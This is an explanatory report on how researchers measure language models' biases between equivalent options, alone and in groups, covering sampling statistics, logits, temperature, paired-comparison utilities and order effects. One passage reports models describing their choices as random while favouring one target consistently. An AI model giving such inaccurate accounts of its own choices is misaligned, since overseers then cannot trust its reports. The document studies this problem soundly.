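# Bias in language model decisions, from single models to groups

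## What does it mean for a model to prefer one of two equivalent options?

People increasingly use large language models, which are programs that continue text, to make choices such as which of two job applicants to shortlist, which software tool to run, or what to name a file. Some of these choices have several equally good answers, but a model can still give one far more often than another, which researchers call a bias. More recently, researchers have begun to study what happens to this bias when many copies of a model, or several different models, have to agree. Groups of models settle on a shared word in one set of experiments and discuss moral dilemmas to reach a verdict in another.

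### From prompt to choice

The text that a person or a program feeds into a model is the prompt. The model splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and computes a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, apply it to the few words that their task allows. If $w_i$ is the logit of word $i$, the probability of that word is

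$$P(i) = \frac{e^{w_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{w_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks. Suppose "left" has a logit 0.2 higher than "right" and no other word is allowed. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "left" 55% of the time. At 0.5, the value that Flint and colleagues used, the figure is 60%, and at 0.1 it is 88%. Near zero the model answers "left" every time. The scores are the same throughout, so a percentage for a model's leaning means little without the temperature behind it.

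The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

Language models rarely give equally valid answers equal probability. If a user asks for a number between 1 and 30, any whole number in that range is a valid answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, computed how three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, divide their probability among the thirty candidates. Two of the models put about 80% on 17. The third split nearly all of its probability between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%). Huang and Liu call this allocation of probability in a given context a "preference", and this report uses the word in the same sense, without implying that the model wants anything.

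A preference between equivalent options depends on both the model and the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes several models whose simulated coin tosses came out nearly even in one language and lopsided in another. A preference measured under one wording may therefore not hold under another.

An agent is one running instance of a model with its own prompt and memory. In the experiments on shared words in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the memory is a passage in the prompt that lists the agent's word, its partner's word, and the points the agent won or lost in each of the last few rounds. Twenty-four agents running on one model start out identical. The model stays the same, but the agents come to behave differently because their memories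 record different events.

### Equivalent options and conventions

Two options are equivalent when the task rewards them equally, so that nothing in it favours either. The standard example is the side of the road. Two drivers approach each other, and each must keep left or right. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical paper, sets out the game with a payoff of 1 to each player if they match and 0 if they do not:

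| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which the players gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that solves such a problem for a whole group. Most later writers start from the philosopher David Lewis's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis requires that everyone follows the pattern, expects the others to follow it, and prefers general conformity so long as nearly everyone else conforms. A convention is also arbitrary, because there must be an alternative pattern that people would have been just as willing to follow if the others had followed it. For example, Americans drive on the right, but they would drive on the left if everyone else did.

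Ashery and colleagues reproduce this structure with words. Two agents each name a word. Both gain 100 points if the words match, whichever word it is, and both lose 50 if they differ.

The two options are strictly equivalent only at the start, however. Once an agent has met partners who all answered "left", "left" is the better choice, and picking it shows good play, not bias. Researchers therefore look for a model's own leaning in its first move, when its memory is still empty. That leaning is not yet a convention, because no agents have coordinated. *Convention for One* argues that even a lone person can have conventions, for instance by always using the same door of a chicken coop in winter so that the snow on that path stays trodden down. But that person is coordinating with their past self, which an agent with an empty memory cannot do.

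### What the word "bias" covers

Ashery and colleagues define bias as "an initial statistical preference for one option over an equivalent alternative". Individual bias is this preference in a single model before it has interacted with any other agent. "Statistical" means that the preference shows only over many draws. A model with no preference could easily answer "left" 52 times in 100, but it would be very unlikely to do so 5,200 times in 10,000.

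People also use "bias" to mean other things, including plain mistakes. A model that gives the wrong capital of Australia has made a factual error, which can be checked in a reference book. Ashery and colleagues point out that the word game has no wrong answers, because any permitted word is acceptable. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) builds this distinction into a mathematical model of agents that see one another's answers. Each agent's pull towards an option combines the influence of the other agents, a part that tracks correctness, and a part that Okawa calls bias. For tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, Okawa sets the correctness part to zero, so any leaning before the agents interact is bias by definition.

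Prejudice has a target, unlike the statistical bias of a model that says 17 more often than 15. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models prejudice in simulated learners that carry arbitrary group labels, A or B. When a prejudiced learner receives an opinion, it adds a fixed amount to its measure of agreement if the speaker shares its label and subtracts the same amount if not, whatever the topic. The paper uses "prejudice" for this individual trait and "discrimination" for the pattern that may appear in the population.

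The hardest distinction is between a bias and a preference with reasons behind it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "values" for preferences that reflect general, non-arbitrary principles, such as favouring outcomes that are good for the world. They asked models to score 100 weekend activities from 0 to 100 and then, in a fresh conversation, to pick between two of them "completely at random". For GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could consult a clock as a source of randomness, and to 0.14 when it could call a coin-flip tool. With the clock, the model often decided what the digits would mean only after seeing them. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic models from the same year, did not favour the activities they had scored higher when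 run at their maximum reasoning setting.

The user had asked for a random pick and had told the model to leave preferences out of it, so a hike and an expensive nightclub were equivalent for the purpose of the task. Favouring the hike was therefore a bias in the statistical sense, even though there may be sound reasons to prefer it. Betley and colleagues cannot rule out that the scores partly track what would be good for the user. Two options can differ in many ways and still count as equivalent if the task gives those differences no weight.

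A bias can help two agents coordinate if they share it, just as two people who have lost each other in a station can meet if both head for the big clock. If two agents each choose "left" with probability 0.5, they match half the time, and each expects 25 points a round under the payoffs used by Ashery and colleagues. If both choose "left" with probability 0.8, they match 68% of the time and each expects 52 points. An agent might even choose a word because it predicts that its partner will. That would be a reason of sorts, but counting first moves cannot distinguish it from blind habit.

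### When the options are "man" and "woman"

A model harms nobody by saying M more often than Q. The same is true when the word game uses pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "straight" and "gay", as Flint and colleagues did, although the leaning looks more serious there. The words are still only labels to match, so a group that settles on "woman" has not treated any woman better or worse. The harm comes when a model with such a leaning hands out something people want.

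*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school hiring a mathematics teacher. The prompt names two candidates, Mary and James, without giving qualifications for either, and the model must choose one. The candidates are equivalent on the information given, so an unbiased model would choose each about half the time over many trials. Marcuzzi and colleagues measure the departure from this with a "parity gap", the probability of choosing one group minus the probability of choosing the other, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as parity. On questions about whether a man or a woman should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had a gap of 0.77 in favour of women, which means it chose the woman roughly 88 times out of 100. The gap almost disappeared when the same model judged the candidates one at a time, answering yes or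 no for each.

This kind of preference acts as a tie-breaker. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that when the prompt held enough information to settle the answer, forcing a comparison no longer made a significant difference. But ties are common in real decisions, and one model may break many of them. A single applicant could not detect a 55 to 45 preference, but over 10,000 evenly matched pairs it would give one group 1,000 more places than the other.

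None of these results alone is enough to establish a general attitude. The models that favoured women for advantages also attributed toxic remarks overwhelmingly to men, and on other tests they followed familiar stereotypes. A model's choice between the bare words "man" and "woman" is weak evidence about whom it would hire.

### From one model to a group

Collective bias is an imbalance in what groups settle on that arises from interaction and goes beyond the members' individual bias. Detecting it requires comparing many groups. If everyone in one country drives on the right, their unanimity alone is not evidence of bias, because the country had to settle on one side or the other. If a hundred separate groups start with no convention and fifty settle on each side, there is no collective bias, even though every group is unanimous. If ninety settle on the right, there may be. Okawa instead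 counts any lopsided consensus on a question without a correct answer as biased, which does not distinguish agreement from bias as defined here.

For each pair of words, Flint and colleagues compare how often a single agent with an empty memory picks a given word with how often whole groups settle on it. They describe three ways in which these two rates can differ.

- **Amplification.** The group goes further in the direction its members already lean. Agents that choose a word 60% of the time might form groups that settle on it 90% of the time. Flint and colleagues saw this with "American" and "Mexican", where groups moved further towards "Mexican".
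- **Creation from neutrality.** The members have no measurable leaning, yet the groups settle on one word more often than the other. This happened with "White" and "African", in favour of "African".
- **Reversal.** The groups tend to settle on the word that single agents choose less often. With "straight" and "gay", agents on their own leaned towards "straight" and groups converged on "gay".

These pairs come from groups of 24 agents running on Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Other models behaved differently on the same words. A group could in principle also weaken its members' leaning. Ashery and colleagues note that collective processes in general can suppress individual traits as well as amplify them.

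Amplification is the least surprising of the three. If each agent slightly prefers a word and tends to copy what has worked, that word's early lead grows. Creation and reversal make a group harder to predict from its members, because a test of a single agent's first choice would show no bias where the group creates one, and the opposite bias where the group reverses it.

### Why moral options are different

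The two options in a moral dilemma, such as letting five people die or killing one person to save them, are not equivalent, because there are reasons on each side that do not depend on matching a partner. A driver who keeps right meets Lewis's last condition, since they would happily keep left if everyone else did. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill the one does not meet it, because they would not change their mind merely because everyone else had started to approve.

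Ashery and colleagues list moral judgements among their examples of convention, alongside handshakes and language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gilbert Harman for the view that moral truths result from social convention. Even if Harman is right, a model facing a moral dilemma has learned from a vast body of human writing in which people condemn some acts and excuse others, so its options are not interchangeable labels.

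When a task rewards two words equally, an even split is the natural standard for measuring bias, so a model that picks "left" in 40% of first moves departs from that standard by ten percentage points. Moral experiments have no such neutral point. If a model approves of killing one person to save five in 40% of its answers, nobody can say that 50% would have been unbiased. Researchers can instead compare the model's usual judgement when it answers alone with its judgement in a group. Flint and colleagues cite work in which groups of three models gave more utilitarian verdicts than single models did, meaning that the groups were more willing to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many.

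Both kinds of experiment test whether a group does something that its members would not do alone. In the word game, agents see only each other's choices and scores, but in a moral discussion they may also exchange arguments, and an agent may change its verdict because of a good argument. The size of the shift from the solo judgement therefore measures influence, not whether the new verdict is worse, which is an ethical question.

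## How is a single model's preference measured?

To tell whether a group amplified or reversed its members' leaning, researchers first need to measure how strongly a single model leans before it interacts with others. The two main methods are asking the model the same question thousands of times and counting its answers, and reading the answer probabilities from its scores without sampling an answer. When there are hundreds of options, researchers ask the model to compare pairs and infer a ranking.

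### Counting the answers

Ashery and colleagues measured a model's preference by counting how often it picked each word in the word game. They gave the model a prompt containing the game's rules and payoffs, the allowed words, and an empty record of past rounds, then asked which word Player 1 should pick. The model had to give its word before its reason. A program recorded the word and sent the prompt again from scratch, shuffling the list each time so that a habit of picking the first word would not be mistaken for a preference. Nothing carried over between trials, so 10,000 trials are equivalent to the first moves of 10,000 separate agents.

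When the allowed words were the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 5,079 trials out of 10,000, or 50.8%. A model with no preference would rarely hit exactly 5,000, just as a fair coin rarely does. The exact binomial test gives the chance that such a model would miss by this much. If each answer is M with probability one half, the probability of getting exactly $k$ Ms in $n$ trials is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

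where the bracketed term is the number of ways to place $k$ Ms among $n$ answers. The test adds up these probabilities for every count at least as far from 5,000 as the observed one, which means 5,079 or more and 4,921 or fewer. The sum is the p-value, here 0.116. An unbiased model would produce a split at least this uneven in about one experiment in nine. Ashery and colleagues follow the usual convention of calling a model biased only when the p-value is below 0.05, so they treated this one as unbiased.

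For ten words they used the chi-square test, which compares all the counts at once:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{(O_i - E)^2}{E}$$

Here $O_i$ is how often the model chose word $i$, and $E$ is the count expected if the model had no preference, which is a tenth of the trials. With ten words, a total above 16.9 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. If one word gets 1,150 of 10,000 answers and the other nine share the rest equally, the total is 25 and the p-value is about 0.003. The test shows only that the answers are uneven, so a researcher has to check the counts to see which word the model favors.

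When choosing from a list of ten letters, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B clearly preferred some letters over others (p ≤ 0.001 for both). Llama 2 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear preference (p = 0.100 and p = 0.410). The list left out A, which Llama 3 chose far more often than any other letter when Ashery and colleagues offered it the whole alphabet.

### What a sample can miss

A p-value of 0.116 means that 10,000 trials were not enough to rule out neutrality, so the model may still have a leaning. More trials can detect smaller leanings, because the random scatter in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. The scatter is about 5 percentage points for 100 trials and half a point for 10,000. To count as significant, a result has to be roughly twice that far from 50%, or about 10 points away for 100 trials and 1 point for 10,000.

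| Trials | Smallest count with p below 0.05 | True leaning that the test would find four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 (61%) | about 65% |
| 1,000 | 532 (53.2%) | about 54.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,099 (51.0%) | about 51.4% |

The last column is based on statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real leaning. With 100 trials, a leaning has to be about 15 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, but with 10,000 trials it only has to be about 1.4 points. Even with 10,000 trials, a model that truly chose M 51% of the time would give a significant result in only about half of experiments.

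The data for Llama 3.1 are consistent with a true share anywhere between about 49.8% and 51.8%. If the true share is 50.8%, a test of this size would fail to detect the bias about two times in three. If the same share had been observed in 40,000 trials, the p-value would have been about 0.002, and the model would have counted as biased.

The result for Llama 3 70B is less clear. It chose M in 48.7% of trials, which is further from half, but Ashery and colleagues ran only 5,000 trials (p = 0.068). At the same rate, 10,000 trials would have given a p-value of about 0.01. This matters because Llama 3 is one of the models they describe as neutral on its own but biased in groups. The ten-letter test is also less sensitive for models with fewer trials. Llama 2 had 4,500 trials and the other models had at least 10,000. A letter that took 11.5% of the answers would stand out in 10,000 trials but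 not in 4,500.

A finding of "no significant bias" means little without the number of trials. A significant bias can also be very small. With a million trials, a 50.1% preference for one of two options would usually be significant at the 5% level, although it would hardly matter in most uses.

### Reading the scores

Flint and colleagues avoid sampling by reading the model's scores, or logits, directly. Their prompt fixes the form of the reply, so the chosen word always comes at a known place. They give the model all the text up to that place, take its scores for only the two allowed words, and convert them into probabilities with softmax. This method needs one calculation instead of thousands of trials and has no sampling error.

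This saves a lot of work when researchers also want to know how an agent behaves later in the game. An agent that remembers up to five rounds of a two-word game can be in any of 1,365 memory states, including the empty one. Flint and colleagues computed the probabilities once for each state and stored them.

A test of whether the two methods agree used Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024, and the words "his" and "her". For each of the 64 possible memories of three rounds, it compared the probability from the logits with 1,000 sampled answers. The two differed significantly in 4 cases, and about 3 would be expected by chance alone at the 5% level. In all four, the model leaned the same way under both methods.

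*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that the method suits single-token answers, and that the first token of a reply may begin a preliminary remark instead of the answer. Discarding the rest of the vocabulary can also mislead. If a model gives "man" a probability of 2%, "woman" 1%, and everything else 97%, the restricted calculation shows a two-to-one preference for "man", although the model would hardly ever say either word. The method also requires access to the scores, which some companies do not provide.

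### A threshold for neutrality

Logits give an exact probability, so a significance test has nothing to do. Almost no model will give two words exactly equal scores, and researchers have to decide how far from even still counts as neutral. Flint and colleagues call a model neutral if its probabilities lie within a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.005 from a uniform distribution, one that gives every word the same probability. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for word $i$, $u_i$ the uniform one, and $m_i$ the average of the two, the distance is

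$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i u_i \log\frac{u_i}{m_i}}$$

For a model that chooses one of two words with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small, this is about $\delta/\sqrt{2}$ with natural logarithms. Setting it equal to 0.005 gives $\delta \approx 0.0071$, so the model may choose either word between 49.3% and 50.7% of the time. With base-2 logarithms, the allowed range is slightly narrower, at 49.4% to 50.6%.

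Ashery and colleagues used the same threshold to find neutral words for the version of Llama 3.1 70B that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. That version chose Q over M with a probability of 52.5%, so they tried random pairs of six-character strings until one pair fell under the threshold, with probabilities of 49.4% and 50.6%.

The Jensen-Shannon limit and the binomial test can disagree. A true probability of 50.8% would lie just outside the limit, but the test did not flag it in 10,000 trials. Resolving this by sampling would take many trials, since about 20,000 are needed just to reduce the margin of error to 0.7 points. Where possible, reading the logits is a better way to test claims that a model is neutral.

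### What temperature does to the result

Both methods report a preference at a particular temperature. When two words are allowed, only the gap between their logits matters. If the gap is $\Delta$ and the temperature $T$, the odds of the favoured word are

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\Delta/T}$$

so halving the temperature squares the odds. A logit gap of 0.5 gives odds of 1.65 to 1 at temperature 1, which is 62%. At 0.5 the odds are 2.72 to 1, or 73%.

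| Logit gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Always the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The last column shows temperature 0, where any gap, however small, gives a unanimous result. Running an identical prompt a hundred times at this setting therefore provides no more evidence than running it once.

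Temperature can determine whether a model counts as neutral. A logit gap of 0.02 is within the Jensen-Shannon limit at temperature 1 but exceeds it at 0.5, the temperature that both Ashery and Flint used. Their percentages would be closer to 50 at temperature 1. For example, if Llama 3.1's true rate of choosing M is 50.8% at temperature 0.5, its logit gap is about 0.016, and the rate would be 50.4% at temperature 1.

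### Ranking many options from pairs

Counting a language model's first choices works for a few options, such as two or ten words, but less well for hundreds, because the model may name the same favourite every time, which shows nothing about how it ranks the others. For larger sets, researchers ask it to choose between two options at a time. They then fit a statistical model that gives each option a number, called its utility, for how strongly the language model tends to pick it.

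The Bradley-Terry model is the simpler of the two standard ones. It says that an option with utility $s_x$ beats one with utility $s_y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

which is the softmax formula for two options at temperature 1. Thurstone's model assumes instead that an option's utility varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The option with the higher value at that moment wins, so

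$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The separate spreads allow for options about which the model's choices are especially erratic.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models can both predict comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose a language model picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that it will pick A over C 91% of the time, and Thurstone's model with equal spreads predicts 92%. If the language model instead picks C over A, its choices form a cycle and no set of utilities will fit them. Researchers therefore test whether preferences are consistent by measuring how well a set of utilities fits them.

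In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's model to 23 language models, the newest from late 2024. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. Because 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that picks the most informative pairs to ask about next. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order at temperature 1.

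The larger models were more consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. For the largest model, preferences among three randomly chosen events formed a circle less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded from these results that value systems have emerged in language models. Their most quoted finding is that GPT-4o's utilities implied trading about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

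They report that the average utilities hardly changed with temperature, with correlations above 0.99. This is compatible with the table above, because lowering the temperature makes every preference look stronger but can leave the order and relative spacing of the options almost unchanged, and a correlation depends only on those.

Other papers have adopted or adapted this approach. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) presented a model with all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each, instead of selecting pairs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences from economic choice tasks, using a softmax rule that also allows for lapses, in which the model picks an option at random. If a model lapses in 4% of choices between two options, it will choose even the option it most firmly prefers only 98% of the time,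 instead of 100%. If the rule did not allow for lapses, a few of them could make a strong preference look weaker than it is.

### Do the utilities measure values?

Critics mostly accept that paired choices fit a ranking, but they dispute what the ranking means. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

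These results do not contradict each other. Forcing a choice shows how a model breaks a tie, which is useful for studying bias between equivalent options. It cannot show that the model would give up ten lives to save one, because it makes indifference look like a preference. But a model might answer "No preference" because its developers trained it to say so about human lives, and still favour one country when it has to choose.

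Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test of consistency. They took 100 of the descriptions from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variants of each, three less attractive and three more so, giving seven versions in order of attractiveness. They compared every version with 30 unrelated descriptions. If a model prefers a description to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version, so it should never choose the description less often as the versions improve. On average across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. The best result was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

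That standard is demanding, since a single dip fails the whole sequence. Ajayi and colleagues also ran all their trials at temperature 0, where a tiny change in the logits can switch a near-tie from "always" to "never", so some of the failures may be close calls rather than real contradictions. But confusion about the ladders cannot explain the result, because the models chose the better rung 97% of the time when they compared two directly. The general direction of the preferences was much more consistent than their exact order.

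A ranking can also predict a model's further choices but little of its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, that predicted 94.4% of held-out paired choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain appeal to do well won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were capable of better work than they produced for the promised outcomes.

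### When the measures disagree

A model's description of its choices can differ from the choices it makes. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked at cases in which a model's output described its choice between two people or groups as random. They swapped the options and asked again. Random choices would select the same target about half the time, but the models did so more than 50% of the time in 19 of 20 combinations of four models and five tests, and 98.5% of the time in one. Telling the models to answer randomly made little difference.

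A model may be able to describe a distribution of answers that it cannot produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had models answer opinion polls in the role of various people. On more than half of the questions in one survey, a model playing the same role gave the same answer every time. Asking for the whole distribution in a single reply cut the error against real survey data by more than half. A model's own estimate of how often it would say "left" therefore can't replace counting how often it does.

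A model's measured preferences also depend on the answer options and the setting. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between values such as privacy and truthfulness, first in the abstract and then in concrete dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Excluding those answers made the remaining choices better predictors of what the models chose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the value rankings from the two settings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because few firm choices remained for ranking the values.

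Written reasoning causes the greatest difficulty. When a model explains itself before choosing, its explanation becomes part of the prompt, and the choice then depends on it. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters with and without written reasoning. The average preference changed significantly on three of the six cultural traits, by as much as 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of reasoning also varies between models. In the ladder test by Ajayi and colleagues, reasoning raised GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6% but lowered GLM-4.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

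Reasoning also makes it harder to measure a preference from logits. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) takes the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning ends, but by then the reasoning has often settled the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 sampled pieces of reasoning lead to M and 40 lead to Q, and the model then gives the option it reached a probability of 99%. The model's overall probability of choosing M is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%, but the probability of M after any one piece of reasoning is either 99% or 1%. The researcher has to sample many pieces of reasoning and average the probabilities, which brings back the sampling error that logits were meant to avoid.

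Ashery and Flint both ask the model to answer before giving its reason, because they argue that reasoning could introduce or amplify a bias. This isolates the effect of the prompt, but it may not match how people use the model. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, one of the four models that Flint and colleagues tested, ordinarily reasons at length before it answers, so its preferences in normal use may differ from the nearly even ones they measured.

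## How is a preference for an option told apart from a habit of order, label or wording?

A model that picks "hike" over "museum" may prefer hiking, or it may be responding to the order of the options, their labels or the wording of the question. A single prompt cannot separate these explanations. To test for a preference, researchers vary the order, labels or wording one at a time, keep everything else fixed, and count how often the choice changes.

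### Swapping the order

Suppose a model chooses the hike 80% of the time when the hike comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average, 60%, is the content share, meaning how often the model picks the hike when each option comes first equally often. Coming first adds 20 points to that share, and coming second subtracts 20. Counterbalancing means using every order equally often. Mazeika and colleagues did this by asking about each pair of events in both orders.

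Averaging percentages works less well near the ends of the scale. If the model chose the hike 99% of the time in first place and 50% in second, the average would be 74.5%, although first place had almost no room to push the figure higher. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid this by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option. Let $u$ be the log-odds of choosing the first option in the original order, and $u'$ the log-odds of choosing the first option after the swap. The content part $c$ and the position part $b$ are then

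$$c = \frac{u-u'}{2} \qquad b = \frac{u+u'}{2}$$

The subtraction removes the effect of position because being first helps either option equally. The effect of content remains because it changes sign when the options swap places.

In the 80/40 example, $u$ is 1.39. After the swap, the model chooses the museum, now listed first, 60% of the time, so $u'$ is 0.41. The content part is 0.49, which corresponds to choosing the hike 62% of the time, close to the simple average of 60%. The position part is 0.90, so the model would choose the first of two equally attractive options 71% of the time. In the 99/50 example, the content part corresponds to a choice rate of 91%, well above the simple average of 74.5%.

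### Separating the letter from the place

In most multiple-choice prompts the first option is also option A. Swapping the texts moves the hike from first place and A to second place and B in one step, so the 20 points could come from the place, the letter, or both. To separate them, a researcher also has to print the letters in reverse, with B at the top. That makes four presentations, shown here with invented figures for how often the model picks the hike:

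| | Hike is labelled A | Hike is labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| **Hike comes first** | 80% | 70% |
| **Hike comes second** | 50% | 40% |

The content share is still 60%. The rows average 75% and 45%, so position adds or removes 15 points. The columns average 65% and 55%, so the letter adds or removes 5 points. If the effects simply add up, any three of the four cells are enough to calculate these three figures, and the fourth can be used to check that assumption.

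The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of options. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and each order allows 24 ways of assigning the letters, which makes 576 presentations. Rotation instead moves every option along one place at a time, so four presentations put each option in each place once. Rotating the letters separately as well takes 16 presentations.

Ashery and colleagues' word game is simpler because each word, such as M, is its own label. They wanted to measure any preference for the letter itself, so they only had to shuffle the list to rule out a habit of order.

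Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, used Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, to run a program that answers questions about research papers. On 50 test questions, it answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its accuracy of 84% did not reveal a problem, but a model without a habit would choose each letter about as often as that letter was correct. If the correct answers were evenly split, with 12.5 for each letter, counts this uneven would have a p-value of about 0.015. Option D was also always last on the list, so the counts fit a preference for the letter and a preference for last place equally well.

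Chauhan put each question to the model twice more, with the option texts in reverse order and then rotated, and took a majority vote of the three answers. Four answers changed, all to the correct option, and accuracy rose to 92%. Some of the original answers had therefore depended on where a text stood in the list. The vote weakened this habit, but because the letters stayed in their usual order, with D always last, the test couldn't show whether the habit was tied to the letter D or to the last position.

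The habit was also weaker than the first count suggests. After the vote, the program still answered D 20 times and got only 4 questions wrong, so D must have been correct at least 16 times. Much of the excess therefore came from the answer key. Chauhan reports that every correction ran in the predicted direction, but the total for D fell by only two, so at most three of the four changed answers can have moved away from D.

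### How often order decides

Order can matter much more than it did there. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models from 2024 or earlier chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Each pair appeared in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 27 runs with a record of which text came first. It counted an item as decided by content if the model picked the same text in both orders, and as decided by order if the model picked the same position both times. The share of items decided by order ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%.

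Some of that is chance, since a model that picked at random would choose the same place twice on half of the items, even with no habit of order. The rate at which models chose the first text is better evidence of such a habit. GPT-3.5 chose it 11% of the time in one run on film summaries by GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 70B chose it 92% of the time with product descriptions by Mixtral. In 18 of the 27 runs, the model-written text won at a significantly different rate when it came first than when it came second.

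A strong habit of choosing by order can be mistaken for a preference. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions against human ones, order decided 72% of the items, compared with an average of 26% in the other runs Żatuchin used for comparison. In the raw figures, the model appeared to favour its own writing unusually little, with a share 19.5 points below those runs. Among the items decided by content, its share was 1.9 points above theirs.

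Order matters most when little else separates the options. Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. For seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, they read the models' scores directly, so random sampling did not affect this version of the test. They then checked whether the same position scored higher in both orders.

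| How the two portfolios compare | Same place favoured in both orders |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| The model's own fitted preferences rate them equal | 42% |

The log-odds explain this pattern. Position can change which option comes out ahead only if $b$ is larger than $c$, and the average size of the content part fell from 6.1 in the first row to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. A habit that does not change the outcome of easy choices can therefore decide a near-tie.

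Buchanan and Foster also offered twelve models two identical portfolios. Nine of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose one of the two more than 95% of the time on average. The first portfolio was always labelled A, so the models could have been favouring either the letter or the position. Replacing A and B with random labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests they were favouring the position. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm here, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way, but the same bias would disadvantage one of two equally qualified job applicants.

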